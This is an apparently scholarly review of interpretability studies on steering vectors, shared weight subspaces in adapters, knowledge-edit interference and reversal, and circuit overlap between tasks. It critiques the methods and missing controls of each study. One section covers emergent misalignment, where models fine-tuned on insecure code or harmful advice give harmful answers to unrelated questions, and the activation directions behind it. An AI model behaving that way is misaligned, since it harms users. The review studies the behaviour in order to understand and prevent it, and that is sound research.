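Jin and colleagues held out 500 of about 16,000 concepts at random, or about 3%, so roughly 97% of the held-out concepts still have their nearest neighbour in the training set. These neighbours may be very close, because sparse autoencoders often split one concept across several features. High scores on this test are therefore good evidence of interpolation, but they don't establish whether the method transfers to concepts far from those in the training set.

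Holding out whole clusters of concepts would be a better test, as would comparing a hypernetwork with a simple baseline that steers with the vector of the most similar training concept. If the hypernetwork did no better than this baseline, it would have learned little more than how to look up the closest training concept.

Success on several benchmarks doesn't show that a method will work on new concepts or situations either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, use one text-guided model to steer many kinds of behavior, but they trained it partly on material from the same sources as several of the tests.

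Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) also tested held-out concepts, using image generators. In *HyperTransport*, they trained a small network on 618 visual concepts, such as painting styles and color palettes. The network takes a concept's vector from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space, and predicts how to rescale and shift the generator's activations. On 158 held-out concepts, it matched the strongest method that fits each concept separately. However, all the concepts affect the look of a whole image, so the held-out ones are of the same general kind as those used for training. CLIP also already places similar concepts close together.

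### Steering with a basis of five vectors

If a few axes are enough, a researcher should be able to handle a new task by choosing a position on each. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, do this with

new h = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₅v₅

The five vectors stay fixed, and only the weights α change between tasks of the same type. The vectors represent the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, for reasoning tasks, and fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness for safety tasks. An automatic search tries 400 sets of weights on 12 examples of the task and heavily penalizes those that make correct answers wrong.

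Across nine tasks and three models, the average improvement was 8.2%. Han and colleagues also tried other bases on the reasoning tasks in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Basis | Code | Social | Arithmetic | Logic | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.1 | 72.3 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 54.0 |
| Personality | 72.3 | 73.1 | 61.6 | 69.3 | 58.0 |
| Personality plus less relevant vectors, first set | 73.4 | 73.8 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 57.4 |
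| Personality plus less relevant vectors, second set | 71.7 | 74.0 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 58.3 |
| Safety | 65.4 | 69.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 55.5 |

They conclude that the basis has to be relevant to the task. The personality vectors were clearly better, but even the less relevant safety vectors improved three of the five tasks over no steering. One of those three is uncertain, because the entries for code and logic are identical down to the standard deviation, which suggests a copying error. The safety vectors did little harm except on logic, where they lowered accuracy below that of the unsteered model.

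Combining vectors also beat the best single vector from the basis, but the comparison is uneven because Han and colleagues tried 400 sets of weights for their own method and only 20 combinations of vector and strength for the single-vector method. The obvious control is to run the same 400 trials with five random directions, since a search that long might find something useful in many subspaces.

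The weights are hard to explain if the five vectors are meaningful axes. For code, the search increased conscientiousness and reduced openness, which seems sensible. But to reduce bias, it lowered fairness and relied mostly on honesty. The best weights for a task also varied widely between models. The vectors may be convenient controls without being the axes on which the models organise these tasks.

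### Predicting the cost of steering

Geometry might also show where to steer before anyone tries it. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study steering with a single fixed vector in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* and argue that many apparent failures come from a poor choice of layer and strength. They tested 20 concepts in three models. For each concept, they used five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions, which gives 500 difference vectors per layer.

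A layer's alignment is the average cosine between all pairs of these difference vectors, measured at the end of the prompt. Steering tended to work best in layers with high alignment. When the search covered only the 15 most aligned layers, it needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to get within 5% of the best result. The final result hardly changed on average, but it was noticeably worse for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points.

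Robertson and colleagues also define a concept's granularity:

granularity = average cosine between vectors from the same question / average cosine between all vectors

If vectors from the same question have an average cosine of 0.8 and all vectors together have an average of 0.4, the granularity is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Vectors from the same question then point in similar directions, but the direction changes from one question to the next, so no single vector works well for all of them. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and to need more trials (a correlation of 0.44). Granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in best scores.

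These measures compare the difference vectors of one concept, much as Braun did, and do not use the concept's position in a family. To test whether the family helps, one would predict a new concept's best layer from the best layers of similar concepts, then check whether this saves more trials than using the concept's own alignment.

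## Whether weight changes share structure: adapters and knowledge edits

Steering leaves a model's weights as they are, whereas fine-tuning and knowledge editing change them permanently. If the changes for hundreds of tasks or facts share a few directions, developers could store them in less space and predict which ones will interfere with each other. But weight changes can be similar for more reasons than activation vectors can. They may involve the same concept, but they may also come from the same base model, random starting point or editing formula.

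### 500 adapters for one model

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, propose that networks of the same architecture converge on one low-dimensional subspace per layer, largely regardless of their training data or starting weights. Their biggest test on language models used 500 LoRA adapters, each of which fine-tunes Mistral-7B-Instruct for a different task. They analysed the adapters' A and B matrices separately. In its simplest form, their method has four steps:

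1. Take the same matrix, such as B at layer 10, from all 500 adapters and place the copies side by side in one wide table.
2. Subtract the average column from every column.
3. Apply the singular value decomposition and keep the leading directions until they hold a chosen share of the variance.
4. Record each adapter's coordinates along those directions, and rebuild the adapter from them.

In every layer, 16 or fewer directions held most of the information. Adapters rebuilt from the shared directions performed well on tasks that had contributed to the basis and on tasks that had not, and storage shrank 19-fold. The method also worked on adapters that give an image generator a particular style. Images made with the rebuilt adapters scored an average of 19.83 for how well they matched their prompts, compared with 19.73 for the originals.

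As a control, Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters from the leftover directions, and these did much worse. This was almost guaranteed, because those directions capture the least variance. The control shows that the leading directions matter, but not that training on different tasks leads adapters to them.

### What the base model contributes

All 500 adapters modify the same model, which may be enough to explain much of the overlap. If a layer computes y = Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to W for one training example is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of x, so training on any task changes the rows of W only along directions in which the model's activations already lie. If those activations mostly occupy a few directions, the weight changes for every task will too.

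The shared directions could also come from the random starting point. LoRA normally starts with B at zero and A at random values. If 500 adapters of rank 16 all started from the same random A, they would share 16 directions before any training, and subtracting an average would not remove them. The B matrices are better evidence because they start at zero. A stronger control would train 500 adapters on the same prompts with shuffled answers. If these adapters also fit into the same 16 directions, the subspace would come from Mistral and its inputs rather than from the tasks.

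Kaushik and colleagues leave such controlled experiments to future work. They prove that enough well-trained models give an accurate estimate of a shared subspace, but they point out that the theorem doesn't imply that a small shared subspace exists.

### Whole networks

Adapters cannot test the claim about starting weights, so the results for complete networks matter more. These are the accuracies before and after rebuilding the networks from a shared subspace:

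| Image classifiers | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, familiar data | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Vision transformers, new data | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Five ResNet-50 networks, some fine-tuned and some trained from scratch | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch, new tasks | 81.0% | 77.9% |

The vision transformers used a 16-dimensional subspace computed from about 500 public models. A drop in accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8% means 40% more errors. Among the five ResNets, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 83.8% for the one that identifies pet breeds.

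Kaushik and colleagues also found rapidly shrinking components in 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and in 177 GPT-2 models. The common base is an even bigger problem here than it is for adapters, because a fine-tuned matrix contains the original weights as well as the changes. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by 1% of its length, the original accounts for about 99.99% of the squared length. Subtracting the average matrix would remove the original, but the simplest form of the method subtracts only an average column. This leaves most of the original in, so the leading components may describe Llama 3 itself.

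Networks trained from scratch avoid this problem and are the best evidence for the hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt each of 20 image generators from a basis computed on the other 19, with comparable image quality. A random subspace of the same size would be the useful comparison, since any network fits into a subspace with enough dimensions.

The shared directions also helped with new tasks. With the directions frozen and only about 10,000 coefficients trained, a vision transformer reached 96.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set, compared with 99.0% when all 86 million weights were trained. The gap was wider on a set of flower photographs, at 90.1% against 98.8%. Comparing these results with those from a frozen random basis with the same number of coefficients would show how much of the success depends on the earlier tasks.

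### When two edits overlap

Knowledge edits are simpler to analyse because a ROME-style edit is a single product r uᵀ, where u comes from the subject's key and r from the change in its value. For facts a and b, the weight changes are Δ_a = r_a u_aᵀ and Δ_b = r_b u_bᵀ.

To measure how much two weight changes overlap, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. The entry of Δ_a in row i and column j is r_a's i-th entry times u_a's j-th entry, so the sum splits into two factors:

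overlap of Δ_a and Δ_b = (r_a · r_b) × (u_a · u_b)

If either factor is zero, the overlap is zero. If the r vectors have a cosine of 0.3 and the u vectors a cosine of 0.2, the edits have a cosine of 0.06. A positive overlap makes the combined change larger than it would be if the edits were unrelated, and a negative overlap makes the edits partly cancel.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, derive this formula and conclude that making the r vectors more nearly perpendicular reduces interference. That is only part of the story. After edit b, the matrix returns a different value for a's key k_a, and the difference is

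Δ_b k_a = r_b (u_b · k_a)

The vector r_a does not appear here, so edit b can disturb the output for a even when the two edits have no overlap as matrices. Perpendicular r vectors send the disturbance in a direction that a's own edit doesn't use. This helps most when two facts concern the same subject, such as the Space Needle's location and its architect, because the keys are then nearly the same and the r vectors have to keep the facts apart.

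### Choosing what to write and where

Editing methods can reduce interference through either factor. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on u. It uses a matrix P that removes the directions in which keys from ordinary text vary. For a single edit, its formula simplifies to

Δ = r (Pk)ᵀ / (μ + kᵀPk)

where μ limits the size of the edit. If k₀ is the key of an old fact and Pk₀ = 0, then Δk₀ = 0, and the matrix returns the same value for that fact as before. These protected directions come from the base model's activations on ordinary text and are the same for every edit.

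Chen and colleagues change r instead. An editor finds the new value by gradient descent, and they add a penalty on the sum of the absolute entries of r, which pushes unimportant entries toward zero. On 2,000 facts in Qwen2.5-7B, the average size of r_a · r_b fell from 541 to 251, while the error in producing the new answers rose slightly, from 0.0152 to 0.0161. Some of the drop must come from the vectors becoming shorter rather than better separated, although the largest entries kept their size. Also reporting cosines would separate the two effects.

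They compared their method with AlphaEdit and with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, new answer given | Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated prompts unchanged | GPT-2 XL, new answer given | GPT-2 XL, unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 92.3% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 62.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.6% | 38.2% | 86.8% | 60.5% |
| MEMIT with sparse r | 99.9% | 70.0% | 87.6% | 67.1% |
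| AlphaEdit with sparse r | — | — | 99.2% | 75.4% |

A prompt counts as unchanged if the model's most likely next token stays the same. In GPT-2 XL, the combination did best on both measures, as expected if the two factors contribute separately. The benefit is still odd, because the penalty depends on individual coordinates, which mean little by themselves in the residual stream. Running the same method in a randomly rotated basis would show whether the coordinates matter or whether any compression of r would give the same benefit.

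### A low-rank core of stored knowledge

Protecting old knowledge gets harder as edits accumulate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time. AlphaEdit's scores fell to zero on both the new facts and unrelated ones. It did much better with the edits in batches of 200, which required only 50 updates.

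Liu and colleagues describe a key as

k = b + Uz + ε

where b is the average key, Uz is a combination of relatively few common directions, and ε is independent variation in each coordinate. They estimate these parts from millions of keys computed on Wikipedia text. The keys are unevenly spread, though not extremely so: the top 1% of singular values make up about 23% of their sum. The method then forbids any weight change that acts on the directions in U, and penalises changes elsewhere according to the remaining variation.

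The penalty also adapts to each edit. Liu and colleagues define an editability E, which is high when a key lies in directions that ordinary text seldom uses, and prove that

Δk = E/(1 + E) × r

An edit with E = 2 moves the output two-thirds of the way to its target, while one with E = 0.25 moves it only a fifth of the way. A fixed penalty therefore leaves some edits incomplete and makes others needlessly disruptive. The method sets the penalty separately for each edit so that E is the same for all of them.

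In Llama 3, adding only the low-rank protection to AlphaEdit prevented the collapse, and the edited model gave 77.8% of the new answers. In GPT-J, the damage to other knowledge remained severe. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 14.3% before editing to 3.6% with AlphaEdit, 4.2% with the low-rank protection added and 6.1% with the full new method.

Liu and colleagues call the directions in U the core of the model's knowledge, but they identify these directions by variance alone. Holmström and colleagues showed with language probes that variance can be a poor guide to content. The name has some support, because Liu and colleagues' method sometimes disturbed the whole key space more than a rival method did and still preserved unrelated facts better. Protecting random directions that hold the same share of the variance would test the claim more directly.

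### Edits in the leading singular directions

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how to identify an edit and undo it using only the edited model. To identify an edit, the method inserts the edited matrix into the model, feeds in five meaningless tokens and trains one layer to output the new answer, such as "Paris". After training on 600 edited matrices, it produced the new answer for 99% of ROME edits outside the training set in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, it still reached 87% on kinds of facts absent from the training set.

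To reverse an edit, they decompose the edited matrix into singular components and delete the largest ones. These are the results for 310 edits per model:

| Model | Similarity of the top component to the edit | Original answer back, 1 component deleted | Original answer back, 15 deleted | New answer remains, 15 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 | 87% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32% | 79% | 2% |
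| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | below GPT-J's | 32% | 63% | 25% |

In GPT-2 XL, the edit is practically the top component, while in Llama 3 it is spread over several leading components. The similarity compares rows, and every row of the edit r uᵀ is a multiple of uᵀ, so the similarity shows which components contain u but doesn't measure r.

The size of the edit probably explains much of the difference between models. The matrix r uᵀ has one nonzero singular value, the length of r times the length of u. If this value is well above every singular value of the original matrix, the edit becomes the leading component, but if it is closer to them, the edit mixes with the original components. So edits end up in the leading directions because ROME makes large changes. This doesn't mean that the model stores its facts there, or that edits share a direction, since each edit can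 produce its own leading component.

Deleting the leading components removes every edit, including useful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to undo only chosen edits. They keep the leading components but multiply each entry of their singular vectors by a learned number between 0 and 1. They train these numbers to move the model's answers about the chosen facts toward its answers with the leading components deleted. In GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, 74% of the answers about the other edited facts stayed the same, compared with 21% after deleting the components.

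Jiang and colleagues conclude that each edit occupies a few entries within the leading components, so edits are separable as long as there aren't too many. The evidence is indirect, because the method trains thousands of numbers to change the answers to particular questions and could succeed without finding where the edits are. A baseline that edits the chosen facts again preserved even more of the other answers (85%). To test the explanation, one could compare the entries that the method shrinks with the known entries of each edit.

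### A common direction after harmful fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. They computed a direction for each model from mean differences in its activations, and most of these directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other. Different weight changes therefore seemed to produce the same change in activations.

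The similarity partly reflects the form of the training data, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips all consist of someone asking for advice and receiving it. They added models trained on code, including versions of the same advice rewritten as code:

| Base model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
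|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes in chat form | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The medical advice had the same content in both forms, but the cosine was only 0.46. So the models share a combination of bad behavior and conversational format, on top of a common base model.

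The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed the medical-advice direction from it, the rate fell to 1.3%, but when they removed the insecure-code direction, the rate rose to 15.3%. This increase is surprisingly large, given that the two directions are nearly perpendicular. The experiment needs a control that removes random directions, since removing some of those might also raise the rate.

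Such controls are a strength of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Three adapters for Qwen2.5-14B, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, shifted activations in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Kaushik and colleagues' adapter collections need a similar baseline. However, Nadaf's three adapters were all trained on advice, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' findings.

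Nadaf also looked for the direction before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the unmodified model the same responses after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the two cases gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces would give 0.0008. Subspaces for formal versus casual style overlapped even more (0.80), so overlap above the random baseline does not show anything special about recklessness. However, about 82% of the shared recklessness subspace lay outside the style subspace.

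Nadaf then intervened on this subspace in both the activations and the weights:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from the activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed in the same way | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, without fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |
| Subspace removed from the weight gradients (26.7% without removal) | 26.6% |

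Removing the subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked bad behavior in general rather than specifically its spread. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the one for the weight gradients. The component of the finished weight changes along the subspace was only 0.3% of their size, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Training apparently reaches the same activations through other weights, so a search for shared structure in the weights could easily miss a direction that is obvious in the activations.

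The direction may also appear on prompts unlike the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports moderate to high overlap between a fine-tune's activation shifts on its training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed the average activation shift from each of several narrow fine-tunes and added it to the original model's activations. Vectors from insecure code and from the three kinds of advice all made the model answer harmful requests more often, and about ten directions were enough for the full effect of the insecure-code vector. But vectors with the same effect can point in different directions, as the 800 code vectors showed.

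Studies of insecure code disagree about whether it shares structure with other domains, and the question is still open. Nadaf found that code shares a recklessness subspace with medicine, finance and sports, but the fine-tunes that Li and colleagues studied had nearly perpendicular directions for code and medical advice. The two studies used different base models, and Nadaf changed the prompt while Li and colleagues changed the weights. Fine-tuning one base model on both code and advice, then measuring how much of each activation shift lies in the recklessness subspace, would show whether the two directions share recklessness and otherwise reflect only format.

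## Whether circuits for different tasks share parts

Circuits aren't vectors, so researchers can't center a family of them or compute its principal components. They can measure how much two circuits overlap, and they can test whether the circuit for one task also supports another. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index:

IoU = parts in both circuits / parts in at least one of them

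The parts may be components (attention heads and MLP blocks), edges between components, or single neurons. The functional test is cross-task faithfulness. The researcher runs the model on task B but keeps only the circuit for task A, and gives everything outside it the activations from an altered prompt with a different answer. Then

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with everything altered) / (score of the full model − score with everything altered)

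A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing.

The IoU of two circuits means little unless it is compared with the IoU expected by chance. If two random circuits each keep a fraction p of a model's parts, they share about p² of all parts, and about 2p − p² are in at least one of them. The expected IoU is therefore about p/(2 − p), which is 0.33 when each circuit keeps half of the parts, 0.05 when each keeps a tenth and 0.01 when each keeps a fiftieth.

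Some researchers report the share of one circuit's parts that also appear in the other. Li and Subramani recount that in 2023 Jack Merullo and colleagues compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one that identifies who receives an object and one that names an object's color, and found that they had 78% of their attention heads in common. If the circuits are the same size, that is an IoU of 0.64. Even one task doesn't always use the same heads. In April 2026, researchers reported that two ways of prompting the same task shared 73% of what they call lexical task heads, or an IoU of about 0.57 for sets of equal size.

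Merullo and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that the shared heads might be necessary for any task.

### Consistent circuits that are not specific

To test this, Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the sentences about John and Mary, multiple-choice questions about an object's color, easy science questions, and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each component matters to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts.

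They then measured two properties:

- consistency, the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit;
- the specificity gap, which is how much accuracy on a task falls when they remove its own circuit, minus the average fall when they remove another task's circuit.

They used two scoring methods. EAP-IG estimates a component's effect by averaging gradients at points between the original prompt and the altered one, while RelP uses different rules for passing credit backward through the network.

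| Parts | Scoring method | Median consistency | Mean specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

A model uses much the same components for a task from prompt to prompt, but removing a different task's circuit hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own circuit. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.56.

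A chance level of 0.05 is too low a baseline for the reported overlap (IoU), because the circuits contain far more MLP blocks than randomly chosen circuits would. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads and only 28 MLP blocks, yet its average circuit has about 38 heads and 20 blocks. Random circuits with the same mix of heads and blocks would have an IoU of about 0.16, while the real average is about 0.35, based on the published counts. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit contains around 22 of the 26 MLP blocks and hardly any heads. Random circuits with that mix would have an IoU of about 0.6, compared with about 0.77 for the real ones. The circuits do overlap more than chance predicts, but by much less than a comparison with 0.05 suggests.

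The same imbalance weakens the result on specificity. A model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at every task, so a gap near zero is almost guaranteed. Smaller circuits give a fairer test. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

They also split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components, using only components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. When they removed the components exclusive to addition, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

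### The 17 components in every circuit

All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Six random circuits with the same numbers of MLP blocks would share about three blocks. They would almost never share a head, so the three shared heads are more surprising than the shared blocks.

One of them, in layer 4, sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. Such heads are common and are called attention sinks. Another, in layer 15, sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, often to the tokens that matter. It sends 34% to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the sentences about John and Mary. The third, in layer 9, splits its attention between the beginning and the body, and attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than most heads do.

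These look like general-purpose roles, but the analysis used only 16 prompts per task and examined where the heads attend, not what information they pass on. Li and Subramani did not examine what the 14 MLP blocks do.

### General machinery or units that are too coarse

Li and Subramani offer two explanations for the overlap. The model may reuse general operations, such as retrieving information from the prompt, across many tasks. Or comparing whole components may be too coarse to show differences between tasks. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without sharing any neurons.

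The neuron circuits mostly support the second explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit has about 916 neurons and shares an average of 51 with each of the other circuits. That overlap is small, though random circuits of the same sizes would share only about nine. Removing a task's own neurons also hurts performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons. The exception is the task with sentences about John and Mary, where removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy.

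The low consistency of neuron circuits limits this conclusion. A task's neuron circuit typically covers about 4% of the neurons that matter for a single prompt, so the comparison between tasks leaves out the other 96%. Some of those neurons may be useful for many tasks, but only on certain prompts.

Li and Subramani tested SAE features only in Gemma 2 2B, where they behaved much like neurons. Average consistency was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were nearly equal, at 28.3% and 29.7% of baseline accuracy, but the feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

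For the sentences about John and Mary, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Low consistency can therefore reflect how the model works, not just noise in the scores.

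Some evidence still points to general-purpose parts. The three shared heads are hard to explain by coarseness alone, and Gemma still lost 26–31% of its accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks when another task's neurons or features were removed. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favor reusable parts. Measuring the overlap between tasks at several points in training would test that idea, but they tracked only consistency within tasks. In OLMo-2-1B, this consistency was highest during the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion training tokens and then declined.

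The scoring method affects which parts end up in a circuit even more than the task does. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average IoU of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks. One of the methods may be wrong, or a task may have several circuits that work. Xi Chen and colleagues reported in 2026 that circuits with little overlap can support the same task, much as different steering vectors can have the same effect.

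### Grammar and other uses of language

Edges allow a finer comparison than components, because two circuits can include the same MLP block but connect it differently. Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a network for language itself, separate from the regions for reasoning and knowledge of the world. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used edges to test whether language models have a similar separation. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which box holds an apple.

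The circuit for each task was the smallest one with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average, these circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's edges, so the overlap expected by chance is at most about 0.015.

| Pair of tasks | Median IoU of edges | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

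Nearly all the overlaps are well above chance, but formal tasks overlap with each other barely more than with functional tasks. The highest IoU, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Cross-task faithfulness separates the two groups more clearly, including for circuits made of components or neurons. Even within a group, though, one task's circuit usually recovers little of another task's performance.

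The edges common to all circuits mostly connect one MLP block to another and run through the whole depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues call these edges an "MLP backbone". Excluding these shared edges cut circuits to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, and the same pairs of tasks still overlapped most.

Those numbers are hard to reconcile if the shared network contains only edges found in every circuit. If such edges made up at least half of each circuit, any two circuits would have an IoU of at least one-third. Hanna and colleagues presumably excluded a broader set, perhaps all edges between MLP blocks. In that case, the result shows that MLP connections make up much of each circuit, but not that every task uses the same ones.

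Studying attention heads alone avoids the MLP problem. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) searched Gemma-9B for the heads it needs to tell correct from incorrect examples in grammar, arithmetic and word problems. It repeated the search 20 times and ranked heads by how often they were selected. The heads for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20% with a loose threshold and about 9% with a stricter one. The most frequently selected heads hardly overlapped between any two tasks.

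Chowdhary and colleagues call the 20% overlap substantial, but they don't report the overlap expected by chance. If the loose threshold keeps half of all heads, random sets would overlap by 33%, so 20% would be below chance. If it keeps half of a smaller pool of candidates, the chance level depends on how much the two tasks' pools overlap. The selected heads also varied between searches, and the study covered only one model and three tasks, so it is weak evidence that each task has its own most important heads.

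### Grouping prompts before naming the task

All of these comparisons start from tasks that researchers defined. But a model may handle two prompts from one "task" differently, or use one mechanism for two tasks. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first show that ordinary circuit discovery can hide such differences. They mixed additions with prompts about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit containing 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B:

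| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks don't work on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both tasks. Only 28% of its edges belong to both of the separate circuits. Another 15% come from the addition circuit alone, 55% from the box circuit alone and 2% from neither. A circuit that supports two tasks may therefore be two mechanisms side by side. The large edge budget probably helps, since Hanna and colleagues typically needed no more than 3% of the edges for one task. With a cruder scoring method, the effect was absent in two of nine pairs of tasks.

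Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names, and tested whether circuits transferred between 136 pairs of variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain.

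| Circuits transfer | Pairs | Median IoU of edges |
|---|---|---|
| In both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction only | 86 | 0.55 |
| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

The edge overlap expected by chance for circuits of this size is about 0.03. Even circuits that fail on each other's prompts overlap more than 15 times as much as that, so an overlap far above chance doesn't establish a common mechanism. A circuit can also transfer much better in one direction than the other. On prompts that ask Qwen2.5-7B about the last of eight boxes, the last-box circuit has a faithfulness of 0.93, while the first-box circuit reaches only 0.27. But on first-box prompts, the last-box circuit does better than the first-box circuit.

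Their alternative groups the prompts before looking for circuits and uses no task label for any prompt:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total score, and mark each edge as in or out.
3. Reduce these long lists to 20 principal components.
4. Cluster the prompts with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of several centers.
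5. Find one circuit per cluster with an existing method.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, each of the seven clusters in GPT-2, seven in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 in Llama 3.1 8B contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2, circuits from the clusters also worked well on their own task and poorly on the other, while circuits from random groups worked on both.

Within a single task, the clusters split some variants and merged others:

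| Variants | Result |
|---|---|
| People with names, or "Person X" and "Person Y" | split exactly in all three models |
| Addition of two or three numbers | split exactly in Llama, the only model tested on arithmetic |
| First, last and middle positions among eight boxes | first and last mostly split off, middle positions mixed |
| Lists of boxes separated by commas or periods | merged completely |
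| "Mary and John" or "John and Mary" | merged in Qwen and Llama, roughly split in GPT-2 |

For these tests, Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to the known number of variants. The automatic rule gave a median of ten clusters when there were only two or three variants, so the method can't yet be used to determine how many mechanisms a task has.

The clusters are most convincing for the seven pairs in which neither variant's circuit transfers to the other. The two variants fell into different clusters in all seven pairs, and in four the circuits from the clusters clearly covered different variants. Circuits from random groups did so in two. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

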